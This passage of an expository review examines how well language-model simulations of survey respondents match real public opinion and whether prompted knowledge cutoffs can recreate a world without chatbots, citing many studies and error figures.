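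The method can estimate opinion on a question in a year when nobody asked it, because people answered *other* questions that year. Those answers determine the numbers for the year and for the people. Nobody has answered any questions in a 2026 without chatbots. A researcher would have to extend the trend in the yearly numbers from 2021 to 2026 and invent a population, because each round of the GSS normally surveys new people.

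ChatGPT did not influence the survey data, which is an advantage, but the numbers representing the year have little effect on the predictions. When Kim and Lee shuffled the years, the system's score for predicting individual answers fell only from 0.857 to 0.849, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the people reduced it to 0.720. Changing the year alone would therefore be a weak way to represent a world without chatbots, and much of the difference would have to come from changing the people.

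### Combining a model with historical answers

Jiang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Matching-LLM*, average a model's answers with answers that real people gave earlier. They took American and Chinese respondents from the seventh round of the World Values Survey and matched each one to a person in the sixth round with a similar age, gender, education, marital status, occupation and income. They then combined the earlier person's answer, H, with a language model's answer for the later person, L:

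M = hH + (1 − h)L

The weight h ranges from 0 to 1. Jiang and colleagues chose the value that made M best fit the real seventh-round answers to 14 questions. For the United States, h was 0.23, and for China it was 0.31.

Averaging helps when the two sources err in opposite directions. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable divorce is, Americans in the seventh round averaged 6.64. The historical answers averaged 5.66 and the model's 6.94, so:

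(0.23 × 5.66) + (0.77 × 6.94) = 6.65

Rounding accounts for the small difference from the 6.643 that Jiang and colleagues report. Averaging helped much less with Chinese answers about homosexuality, where the real average was 2.34. The historical average was 2.50, but the model gave 5.68, which pulled the combined figure up to 4.69 and made it far less accurate than the old survey alone.

The surveys in both countries predate ChatGPT, so the historical answers are suitable for B, although they become more outdated each year. Choosing h is harder, because it requires real answers from the population whose opinions the researcher wants to predict. A researcher could reuse a weight from two earlier surveys, assuming that opinion changes at a similar rate and the model makes similar errors. That assumption is weak, because the best weight depends on the task. Jiang and colleagues gave past results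 a weight of 0.82 in a forecast of the 2024 American presidential election.

### Asking for one answer or for all of them

Apart from Kim and Lee's system, these methods usually ask a model for one person's answer at a time and then combine the answers. The alternative is to ask the model directly what percentage of a population would choose each option.

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting percentages from a model: reading the probabilities it assigns to the answer words, having it write a sequence of 30 answers, and having it state the percentages directly. The paper measures error by *total variation distance*, half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and simulated percentages. If 57% of people say yes and 43% say no, but the simulation gives 80% and 20%, the distance is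 (0.23 + 0.23) / 2, or 0.23.

GPT-4's average error was 0.55 when the researchers read its probabilities, 0.28 when they used the sequence, and 0.23 when it stated the percentages. Assuming that every answer was equally common gave an error of 0.36, so reading GPT-4's probabilities, the method Argyle and colleagues used with GPT-3, was less accurate than guessing without any information.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) traced much of this problem to post-training. When asked to pick a random number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o, a post-trained model, picked 42 in 78% of attempts. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it chose A in all 200 separate attempts, even though it could state the two percentages correctly. On survey questions, 57% of the tested combinations of person and question produced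 the same answer in all 50 repetitions.

Several base models had average errors of about 0.2 on simple sampling tasks, while their post-trained versions had errors of 0.34 to 0.54. In another family of models, the error increased after each stage of post-training. Raising the temperature setting, which makes unlikely words more common, could not correct the worst cases. One of these cases would have needed a temperature of about 17, but the maximum was 2.

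This failure could hide AI's influence completely. Suppose a model always gives the majority answer of each age group in the basic income example. Without chatbots, the two younger groups say yes and the oldest says no, so simulated support is 80%. With chatbots, each group's majority answer is the same, so simulated support is still 80%. The simulation would show no effect from AI when the true effect is five points.

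Jang and colleagues tested two methods on 100 questions from real American surveys. Simulating 100 people gave an error of 0.46, while asking the model directly for the percentages gave an error of 0.22. Some uses still require individual answers, such as learning what reasons people might give. Varying the wording of the question, the order of the options and the position of the description in the prompt reduced the error from simulating individuals to 0.36.

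A researcher could ask a model directly what percentage of Americans would support basic income in a 2026 without chatbots. This would require no new human data, but a recent model's training text includes a lot of writing by people who already live with AI. Jang and colleagues had real survey results to compare the model's answers with, so they could show that direct questions worked better. They acknowledge that for a new population without such results, nobody can check in advance how accurate the stated percentages are.

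## How closely do simulated respondents match real people?

Simulations of people alive today are the easiest to check, because researchers can ask real people the same questions and compare the answers. If a model can't reproduce current public opinion, there is little reason to trust its account of opinion in a world without chatbots. So far, simulated samples often come close to the national average on questions pollsters routinely ask. They do worse on unfamiliar questions and small groups, and they make people's opinions look more consistent with one another than they are.

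The earliest results were encouraging. In the study by Argyle and colleagues, the correlation between GPT-3's simulated votes and real votes was at least 0.90 (where 1 would be a perfect match) in all three presidential elections. But votes are unusually easy to predict, because most Americans vote for the party they identify with, and the backstories usually included the person's party.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT play different people and rate how warmly each one felt towards 11 social and political groups. The average ratings were close to those in the American National Election Studies, but they varied less from person to person. The researchers also compared regression coefficients, which describe how much a characteristic such as age or party predicts a rating when the other characteristics stay the same. The simulated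 coefficients were unreliable. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, notes that research on synthetic answers has found some coefficients with the wrong sign, so a characteristic that predicted warmer ratings among real people could predict cooler ones among simulated people. ChatGPT's answers could also change from one month to the next as OpenAI updated the model.

### Averages

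In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran one of the largest tests of digital twins. They invited people who had already answered about 500 questions for the Twin-2K-500 project to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury shopping. They then asked each person's twin the same questions. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' average differed from the people's average by 0.35 standard deviations.

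On a yes-or-no question that divides the public roughly in half, one standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so an error of that size would be about 17 points. The shift AI caused in the basic income example was only five points. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would estimate the average about as accurately as asking all the twins.

Giving the model more information about each person reduces the error. Park and colleagues compared real answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, with answers simulated by Claude Opus 5.5. When the model had only demographic facts, the simulated averages were off by 0.31 standard deviations. When it also had each person's interview and survey answers, the error fell to 0.16, or about eight percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question.

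Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets from more than 130 countries to compare 45 models. Their score uses total variation distance, the measure of the gap between real and simulated percentages described earlier:

S = 100 × (1 − model's error / error from guessing equal shares)

A model would score 100 if it predicted the share of people choosing each answer perfectly, and 0 if it did no better than assuming equal shares. The best model scored 40.8. If assuming equal shares gave an average error of 20 percentage points, a model with that score would have an average error of about 12. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below 0.

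Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, but it dates from early 2025, so current models may well do better. Larger models scored higher, and scores correlated closely with performance on a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Letting a model reason for longer before answering did not help.

Results outside the United States also vary a great deal. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante and Verelst, 2025) compared 189,696 synthetic profiles with a representative survey in Chile. Accuracy was above 0.90 on questions about trust but differed substantially across questions, so the trust results alone would greatly overstate how reliable the method is.

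Pollsters have reached harsher verdicts. The Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) concludes that synthetic surveys of digital twins do a poor job of estimating the public mood. The survey company Verasight tested synthetic polls on 14 races for the US Senate in 2026, before anyone knew the results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports a typical error of 8.3 points in the margin between the two parties, compared with 6.4 points for polling averages from the same day. (These are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses.)

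Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The gap between synthetic and real polls is also smaller than the headline suggests. Moving one point of support from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two, so the synthetic polls were off by about four points on each candidate's share and the real polls by about three. A four-point error could be tolerable for a rough forecast, but it would make a five-point shift hard to detect.

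The errors also tend to go in particular directions. In the studies by Peng and colleagues, twins were more trusting than the people they represented and more willing to pay taxes for universal health care. They were also more relaxed about technology, being more accepting of hiring by algorithm, for example, and finding targeted advertising less intrusive. A simulation with these leanings could overstate support for basic income and would be especially unsuitable for asking what people think of AI. But Park and colleagues found almost no liberal or conservative lean on 92 questions related to ideology, so such biases probably depend on the model and the subject.

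When Peng and colleagues asked questions with correct answers, the twins also tended to get them all right, unlike the people they simulated. The twins reasoned more like the ideal decision-makers of economics textbooks, too. This makes it harder to estimate what people would think without AI. Consulting a chatbot may make people better informed, so a twin meant to represent someone who has never used one could still answer like someone who has.

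Small changes to the prompt can move the average too. In *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) tested 18 models on 30 policy questions from a 2021 survey of more than 17,000 Americans. Reordering the facts about the respondents, without rewording them, could change a model's estimate of public support by ten points or more. If a researcher's prompts for a world with chatbots and a world without them also differed slightly in order, the researcher could mistake the effect of the order for the effect of AI.

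### Spread

Simulated people usually agree with one another more than real people do. In 154 of the 164 outcomes that Peng and colleagues measured, the twins' answers had a smaller standard deviation than the real people's answers. In the GSS simulations by Park and colleagues, the standard deviation was 70% of the real one when the model was given only demographics, and 87% when it was given interviews and survey answers.

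One cause is that the model keeps giving its usual answer even when it has plenty of information about a person. Peng and colleagues compared each twin, whose prompt included the real person's 500 answers, with the same model given no personal information. On average, the twins' answers were closer to this generic respondent's (a difference of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's (0.252). Park and colleagues found the same when the model was given only demographics, but the opposite when it was given interviews and survey answers. Those simulations matched the real person 73% of the time and the generic respondent 64%.

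Simulated respondents can greatly exaggerate how many people share the most common view. Özkan simulated people from 2,414 real respondents to the World Values Survey in Turkey and used their values to predict their votes in a past national election. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but it won 88.0% when the model chose separately for each simulated person. Supporters of two very different parties had given similar answers about their values, so the model had little basis for telling them apart. The Pew chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that synthetic respondents in the United States also made some answers look nearly universal.

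Some of this narrowing in the range of answers also occurs with other prediction methods. Any method that tries to predict as many individuals correctly as possible will give everyone in a group the majority answer, even if the majority is only 57%. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on a Taiwanese election survey. Predictions from a conventional statistical method had 72% of the real standard deviation on average, compared with about 85% for the two best language models.

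Asking the model for the percentages directly, instead of asking one simulated person at a time, avoids the pile-up, but in Özkan's tests it overcorrected. In three model families, the standard deviation rose from roughly half the real value to between 1.26 and 1.37 times that value. The percentages became more accurate overall, but they would make the public look more divided than it is.

Hu and colleagues found that post-training improved simulations of questions on which most people agree and worsened simulations of questions that divide them. They traced this to two opposing effects. Post-trained models are better at following the instruction to simulate a group, but they favour a few answers too strongly, as in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. The best base model scored only 15.9 on SimBench, so switching to a base model to recover the spread of answers could lose more accuracy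 than it gains. Basic income is the sort of divisive question on which post-training makes simulations worse.

### Groups

Simulation errors are largest for people who are hard to survey, though companies sometimes advertise simulation as a way to hear from them. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* gives an average error of more than 10 points for subgroups, even on approval of Donald Trump, where the error for the whole country was about four. Some of this may be sampling error in the human survey, which also interviews few people from small groups. But Smith and colleagues at Pew, which, unlike Verasight, does not compete commercially with synthetic surveys, also found especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults.

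*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared answers from three leading models with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's overall average. The models were less accurate for people with less education or income, people without work, and racial and ethnic minorities.

Studies disagree about whether models make groups too similar or too different. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* reports that models exaggerate differences between demographic groups. *Necessary for What?* (2026) finds that models flatten or even reverse differences in attitudes between groups, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Ratto found both errors, depending on the subject, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways on the same question.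 A researcher therefore can't correct the results by shrinking or stretching every difference by the same amount.

Simulated respondents differ from real people partly because models tend to treat every fact in the prompt as relevant. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) changed one demographic detail at a time and found that models reacted to all of them, including some that made no such difference among real people. Shor and colleagues found that models relied mostly on party. This works for a typical Republican but fails for people who don't fit the stereotype, and accuracy fell substantially for rarer combinations such as Black Republicans.

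Detailed information about each person also narrows some gaps in accuracy between groups. When Park and colleagues gave the model only demographics, its accuracy on the GSS differed by 6.9 percentage points between the best- and worst-predicted education groups. When they gave it interviews and survey answers, the gap fell to 2.7 points. Real people's consistency when they answered the same questions two weeks later differed by 3.5 points between education groups, so a 2.7-point gap is no larger than one would expect. The gap by income also shrank, but the gap by religious attendance grew slightly.

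Errors about groups matter especially for the baseline because AI probably doesn't influence everyone equally. In the earlier example, chatbots raised support for basic income by eight points among people under 35 and by three among those over 64. A simulation that made the age groups too similar might get the overall shift right but miss that difference. One that exaggerated their differences might make it look as if chatbots had affected only the young.

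### Relations between answers

People's opinions are less consistent than political stereotypes suggest. Someone might support basic income, oppose abortion and have no view on foreign aid. Simulated people tend to have more consistent views.

Park and colleagues measured this in three ways, shown here for the GSS:

| Measure | Real people | Model with interviews and surveys | Model with demographics |
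|---|---|---|---|
| Average strength of correlation between two answers | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Variation that a single underlying dimension accounts for | 14% | 24% | 43% |
| Average strength of correlation between an attitude and ideology | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.57 |

The second row shows how much of the variation in people's answers a single scale, such as one running from left to right, could explain. It would explain rather little for real people, but more than two-fifths for simulated people based only on a demographic description. *Plausible but Not Valid* also reports that simulated answers are too coherent, and warns that this leads researchers to overestimate the strength of the relationships they study.

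Suppose chatbots have made people more favourable to basic income, and a researcher wants to know what else would be different if they hadn't. If the model links opinions too closely, lowering simulated people's support for basic income may also lower their support for unions, immigration and environmental laws. The simulation would then wrongly show that AI had changed the public's whole political outlook, when it had changed only their opinion of basic income.

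### Individuals

Predicting one person's answer is harder than predicting an average, and the raw scores can be misleading. If 90% of people agree with a statement, a model can be right 90% of the time by always predicting agreement. Shor and colleagues therefore use a measure called the *proportionate reduction in error*:

PRE = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁

E₁ is the number of errors from giving everyone the most common answer, and E₂ is the number of errors the model makes. A PRE of 1 means the model makes no errors, and 0 means it does no better than giving everyone the most common answer.

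Applying this measure to the GSS results of Park and colleagues and the Taiwanese results of Ku and colleagues gives:

| Test | Source of the prediction | Correct | PRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Most common answer | 59.3% | 0 |
| United States | Model with demographics | 60.4% | 0.03 |
| United States | Model with interviews and surveys | 72.8% | 0.33 |
| United States | Same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.50 |
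| Taiwan | Most common answer | 46.6% | 0 |
| Taiwan | Best language model | 52.1% | 0.10 |
| Taiwan | Random forest | 58.3% | 0.22 |

How closely people match their own answers two weeks later is a useful benchmark, because we shouldn't expect a simulation to predict people better than they predict themselves. By that standard, the simulations of Americans that used interviews and surveys did well. Much of the remaining error comes from people changing their minds or answering carelessly. The simulations that used only demographics were nearly useless for predicting individuals, even with a very capable model.

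In the Taiwanese test, Ku and colleagues gave each language model a person's answers to 28 questions and asked it to predict their answers to 14 others, with no examples from other respondents. The random forest, a conventional method that combines many decision trees, learned from about 960 people who had answered those 14 questions. It is impressive that a language model came within about six points of it. But the prompts also included the percentage of the whole population that had chosen each answer, which made the task easier. A researcher studying a world without chatbots would not have these percentages, because the simulation is meant to estimate them.

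Accuracy also depended on the subject. The Taiwanese simulations were right 67% of the time about which party a person thought would best improve welfare, an opinion closely tied to party loyalty. They were right only 23% of the time about whether Taiwan should move towards independence or unification with China. That question had an 11-point scale, which made exact matches harder, but the random forest was still right 56% of the time, so the other answers evidently contained useful information that the language models didn't use. Ku and colleagues suspect that the models hedged because the subject is politically sensitive.

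Peng and colleagues got much less encouraging results for individuals. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers averaged 0.20, which they compare to the correlation between height and intelligence. They also scored how close each answer was, with 1 for an exact match and 0 for the largest possible miss. Random answers scored 0.629, simulations given only demographics scored 0.746, and twins given the full record scored 0.748, so the hundreds of extra answers made almost no difference to the score.

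The extra information did help the twins put people in the right order. In an example from the paper, two people with similar backgrounds rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A simulation based on demographics might give 3 for both, while the twins might give 3 and 5. All four answers are off by one point, but only the twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

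Detailed records helped much more in Park and colleagues' study than in Peng and colleagues', perhaps because Park and colleagues used a newer model and had long interviews as well as survey answers. They also tested it mainly on well-known GSS questions, while Peng and colleagues used many questions that nobody had asked before. The model may not be the main reason, because Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro and found no great improvement. Even with Claude Opus 5.5, interviews and surveys did not help Park and colleagues predict how people would behave in economic games with real money. The simulations were about as accurate as predicting the average choice for everyone.

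### Predicting the effects of experiments

A simulation might misjudge the level of support for a policy but still predict correctly how far something would change it. This possibility is important for measuring AI's influence, which is a difference between two levels. Let e be the simulation's error in the world with chatbots and f its error in the world without them. Then:

Estimated shift = (O + e) − (B + f) = s + (e − f)

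If the simulation overstates support for basic income by eight points in both worlds, it will put support at 65% with chatbots and 60% without them. Both figures are wrong, but the five-point difference is correct. A survey can measure the simulation's error in the world with chatbots, but nobody can observe its error in the world without them, so trusting the difference requires some reason to expect the two errors to be similar.

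Experiments provide the best evidence, because they compare people who received some treatment with people who did not. Hewitt and co-authors had GPT-4 simulate 70 preregistered experiments. According to Ku and colleagues, the predicted effects had an adjusted correlation of 0.91 with the real ones. Park and colleagues, using interviews and surveys, found a correlation of 0.92 across five experiments. These results are much better than most of those for averages or individuals, and they suggest that models can often predict which treatments will have large effects and which small.

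The sizes of the effects were less accurate. Predictions can correlate perfectly with the truth even if every one is five times too large. In the experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the typical effect was 8.2 times too large when the simulation used only demographics and 4.9 times too large when it used interviews and surveys. This is partly because simulated answers vary less than real ones, and the researchers measured effects relative to the standard deviation. A real effect of 0.1 standard deviations, roughly the five-point shift in the basic income example, could look like 0.5 in a simulation.

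Very small effects are even harder to simulate. In one of the five experiments, the effect on real people was 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Simulations based only on demographics gave 0.23, and those based only on survey answers gave −0.16, a significant effect in the opposite direction. Simulations that included interviews correctly showed no significant effect. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of quiet persuasion by a chatbot had a similarly small effect, 0.034. Özkan cites research in which 68% to 83% of effects that were absent in people became statistically significant in synthetic data. So a simulation could easily indicate that chatbots had changed opinion on a subject when they had not.

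Simulated people may also react to changes that should make no difference. When Özkan changed a prompt in a way that was relevant to the question, the average answer moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale. An irrelevant change moved it by 1.49 points. This was a small test on one model, but it shows why researchers need to test irrelevant changes as well as relevant ones before they interpret a difference.

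These experiments also differ greatly from removing chatbots from society. In a typical survey experiment, people read a message or consider a situation and then answer questions. Removing chatbots would change what millions of people read and whom they talked to over several years. Good predictions of brief experiments are encouraging, but they do not show that a model can predict changes on that scale.

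Anthis and co-authors, whose argument Ku and colleagues summarise, are more hopeful. They identify five problems with simulations that they think can be fixed: simulated people are too similar, they are biased, they tend to say what the user seems to want, they can reach humanlike answers in ways no human would, and they may fail in situations unlike those in the training text.

The improvements reported by Park and colleagues support this view for some of the problems. Using interviews and surveys removed about half of the typical distortion seen with demographics alone. Training a smaller model on other participants' information and answers removed 69% of it and raised accuracy on the GSS to 75.2%. But that training used real answers to the same questions the model then predicted, and nobody could provide those for a world without chatbots. Newer models are not always better either. GPT-4o's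 simulations from demographics had almost the right spread, while those of the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 were too narrow.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Verasight's researchers built the best simulation they could and compared it with their own surveys. According to Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, the simulation could reproduce overall partisan opinion on a few prominent political questions but failed on almost everything else. In Verasight's first study, the models had come fairly close on Trump's approval rating but predicted opinion badly on new or less polarised questions. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, found that synthetic samples also failed to match human answers on non-political questions. Verasight has an interest in finding faults with simulated respondents, but it would have no reason to invent the cases where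 they matched real people.

Pollsters publish presidential approval figures almost every week, and many end up in the text used to train language models. A model can therefore get close to the correct figure by reproducing an old poll result, or by applying the pattern that nearly all Republicans approve of a Republican president. Neither helps much with a question that nobody has asked and on which the parties have no clear position.

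Other research has also found signs of recall. Peng and colleagues tested whether digital twins show the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. The twins showed it strongly in a well-known version of the experiment but not in a new version. When Özkan asked a model directly for the result of the past Turkish election, its answer was closer to the official result than the survey respondents' reports of their own votes were. The model could recall the result from its training text without simulating voters.

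Models in these tests must have made some inferences, not just recalled their training text. Özkan also found that models predicted ten other attitudes better when they were given five of a person's values, and Park and colleagues removed test questions that overlapped with the interviews or with other survey questions. But the inferences were about people in the present-day world, which the training text describes at length.

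Nobody has polled a 2026 without chatbots, so the baseline is about as unfamiliar as a subject can be. Anthis and co-authors regard failure in unfamiliar situations as the most fundamental of the five problems. With a question like basic income, the failure could be hard to notice. The wording is familiar and the training text contains many real polls, so a model might correctly put support in the present world at 57%. When the model is asked about the world without chatbots, its answer might reflect the same polls and be 57% again. The researcher would conclude that AI had not changed opinion, and the model's accuracy on present-day opinion would make that conclusion look more trustworthy than it was.

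## Can a model be told to answer as if AI did not exist?

The easiest way to look for the baseline is to add an instruction to a current model's prompt. The instruction can set a date, such as "Answer using only information from before November 2022" (a *prompted cutoff*), or state a premise, such as "It is 2026, and nobody has ever released a generative chatbot." Either takes a minute to write and can be used with any model, including those whose weights are private. But an instruction does not change the weights, so whatever the model learned in training about chatbots, and about a public that uses them, can still affect its answers.

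Even if a model followed an instruction to answer as if it were 2022 perfectly, it would give the opinions of 2022, and a researcher would still have to account for the next four years, as with an old survey. To ask for today's opinions in a world without AI, the researcher has to tell the model to suppose that AI does not exist. Most of the experiments have tested date cutoffs, because researchers can check the answers. The results are also a useful guide to how well the no-AI instruction would work, since a model that can't leave out everything after a date will probably struggle to leave out only chatbots and their effects.

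### Facts and their consequences

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, built three sets of questions whose correct answers depend on the cutoff. They told each model that its memory ended on a certain date and that it had never learned anything later, however obvious it seemed. These are the average results for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1:

| Test | Questions | Example | Success |
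|---|---|---|---|
| Direct facts | 675 | Who is the US president? (2022 cutoff: Joe Biden, not Donald Trump) | 82.5% |
| Word meanings | 303 | What does "TikTok" mean? (cutoff around 2010: the sound of a clock, not the video app) | 70.0% |
| Indirect consequences | 689 | When are the Tokyo Olympics? (2018 cutoff: 2020, not 2021) | 19.2% |

The Olympics took place a year late because of the COVID-19 pandemic, which the question doesn't mention. A model has to leave out the pandemic and then work out that the Games would have followed their usual four-year cycle. The models rarely did this. The score for word meanings is also slightly inflated, because a definition counted as a success if it moved closer to the old meaning, even if it still described the new one.

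The basic income question is most like the one about the Olympics. It does not mention chatbots, so the model has no fact to withhold and must instead work out what people would think if chatbots had not given them arguments or made them worry about their jobs. The same is true of questions about whether illustration is a good career, or how far people trust news photographs. A model could avoid mentioning AI image generators and still give the wary answer of someone who has seen hundreds of fake pictures.

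Public opinion is also harder to predict than when the Olympics will be held. A model that leaves out the pandemic can work out the Olympics from their four-year cycle, but no such rule gives the level of support for basic income in a 2026 without chatbots. One of the test questions comes close to this subject, asking how Nvidia's share price will perform in 2023, as seen from 2021. The expected answer is gradual growth, because the boom that followed ChatGPT had not yet happened.

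Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering, did much better on indirect consequences. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded about 71% of the time and OpenAI's o3 about 51%, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3 and 17% for GPT-4o. But o3 did worse than GPT-4o on word meanings.

### Reminding the model of the date

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried having the model write one short sentence before each answer. In *Self-Recall*, the sentence restates the cutoff. In *Question-Recall*, it gives relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. They used the questions from Gao and colleagues and compared these prompts with two common ways of eliciting reasoning. The table shows how often each model chose the right answer to the questions about indirect consequences:

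| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction alone | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| + think step by step | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| + make a plan, then solve | 36.4% | 31.7% | 56.4% |
| + Self-Recall | 53.2% | 64.6% | 68.4% |
| + Question-Recall | 43.6% | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| + Self-Recall, then Question-Recall | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

Asking GPT-4o to think step by step halved its score. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning at length brings up facts from after the cutoff, which then determine the answer. In one example, the question is when YouTube's Partner Program launched and the cutoff is 2005. When prompted to think step by step, the model wrote a short history of YouTube and then gave the real date, 2007. With Self-Recall, it wrote that its information ended in 2004 and then chose "Never launched", which was scored as correct.

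That example is also a reason to be cautious about the gains. The model can choose "Never launched" just by withholding a fact, without working out how the world would have developed, as a researcher needs it to do for B.

With the combined prompt, models still got 30% to 41% of these questions wrong. The prompt hardly improved the scores for word meanings, and one model wrote that its knowledge ended before 2003 and then gave the modern definition of "flash mob". In another test, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 whether each of 900 wars, battles and other events had ever happened, after giving it a cutoff at or before the year of the event. It wrongly answered yes 28% of the time with the plain instruction and about 10% with the combined prompt. Asai and colleagues warn that their prompts "cannot guarantee true forgetting".

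The scores also depend heavily on how researchers set up the test. With the same instruction, GPT-4o succeeded on 14% of the questions about indirect consequences in the first study and about half in the second. The second study offered four possible answers instead of two and dropped any question that one of its models got wrong when it wasn't given a cutoff. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often a simulated survey would succeed.

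### Leakage that does not show

A model told to ignore events after a certain date can appear to comply while its answers still reflect those events. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some of the questions were settled before all nine models' training cutoffs, and the rest were settled after all of them. The models were told to use only information from before 2023, which should have made them forecast both sets equally well if the instruction worked. They still did better on the events in their training text, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the two sets.

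The older questions were not simply easier, because human forecasters did about equally well on both sets. Another comparison used questions from late 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2's training text covered and GPT-5.1's did not. The researchers measured error with the *Brier score*:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the probability the model gives, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204 on the same questions, although the two models did about equally well on events that neither had information about.

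Leakage was also hard to detect. When reasoning models wrote out their reasoning, 98.8% of it didn't refer to anything after the cutoff. Yet these models had a larger advantage than other models on events from their training text (0.097 against 0.067). A researcher therefore couldn't rule out leakage by checking that simulated respondents never mention ChatGPT.

This is compatible with the good results for reasoning models on the Olympics type of question, because the two tests measure different things. A reasoning model may be better at working out which answer a cutoff calls for when there is an obvious one, but still draw on later events when there isn't. Survey questions usually have no obvious answer.

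The instruction's effect also varied by subject, closing 91% of the gap for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that models absorb heavily reported events more deeply. If so, the arrival of chatbots will be among the hardest events to suppress.

Careful wording can reduce leakage. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that "use only information available before" a date worked better than "assume today is" that date, and that the instruction worked better before the question than after it. The less effective wording is the more natural way to introduce a character in a simulated survey. Even with a cutoff instruction, newer models still leaked on factual questions. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave the later answer about a fifth of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 42% of the time. Some of these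 answers may have been good forecasts, because the test counted any correct answer as leakage.

Ding and colleagues also trained small models to criticise answers that used later facts. In one model, this cut leakage on factual questions from 77% to under 1%. In longer, encyclopedia-style answers, the share of claims that came from after the cutoff fell only from 22% to 14%. A simulated respondent's explanation of an opinion is more like these longer answers.

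These experiments all concern events, but *ChronoCulture* (2026) examines attitudes, comparing six models' simulated survey answers with real ones from different countries and years. Naming a year did not reliably help. The models' answers for different years stayed close together, and when attitudes had changed a lot, the models captured the direction of the change better than its size. They did worst on political and economic topics and on many non-Western populations. A model told to answer as the public of 2022 may therefore give answers close to its usual ones, which would make AI's influence look smaller than it is.

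### When removing AI changes other things too

When a prompt states a premise instead of a date, the model also has to recognise that the question is about a changed world and then reason consistently within that world (*Better Think Thrice*, 2026). Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) found in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* that models often ignore such a premise and rely on what they learned in training. A simulation using a model that did this would show no effect from AI.

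A model can also change too much. Gui and Toubia (2023) showed this in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* by asking GPT-4o mini to play a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They also surveyed about 1,000 Americans. Real people became less willing to buy as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers were most willing to buy at middling prices and less willing when the product was very cheap.

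To find out why, the researchers had the model fill in details that the prompt had left out. When the price was higher, the model also gave a higher price for a competing product, a higher price on the shopper's last visit and a later expiry date. Changing today's price in an experiment cannot change what the shopper paid last time. The researchers meant to change only the price, but the model treated it as a clue about the rest of the situation. In ordinary text, a high price is a clue to the kind of shop, and a very low one may mean that the food is about to go off.

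The same could happen with a prompt like this:

> You are a 44-year-old nurse in Ohio. There are no AI chatbots. Should the government guarantee every adult a basic income? Answer yes or no.

The researcher wants the model to follow this chain, where each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

No chatbots → different reading, conversations and worries about work → opinion on basic income

The model may follow this one instead:

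No chatbots ← an earlier decade → opinion on basic income

In the second chain, the period shapes the nurse's opinion, and the absence of chatbots is only a sign of the period. This is a natural reading, because almost every society in the training text that lacks chatbots is from before 2022. If the model answered as if it were 2021, its answer would be no better a baseline than an old survey. If the prompt left out "in Ohio", the answer might reflect a poorer country. Adding "It is 2026" would help, but the model might then answer as if a government had banned chatbots or some disaster had prevented them.

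Giving the model more background, so that it has less to guess, helped Gui and Toubia only up to a point. In a test on a second group of real people, the average error in the predicted share of buyers was 22 percentage points when the prompt gave 14 demographic facts about each person. Adding a score for how freely the person spent money cut the error to 10 points. As the researchers added more, including attitudes to risk and the environment, the error rose back to about 20 points.

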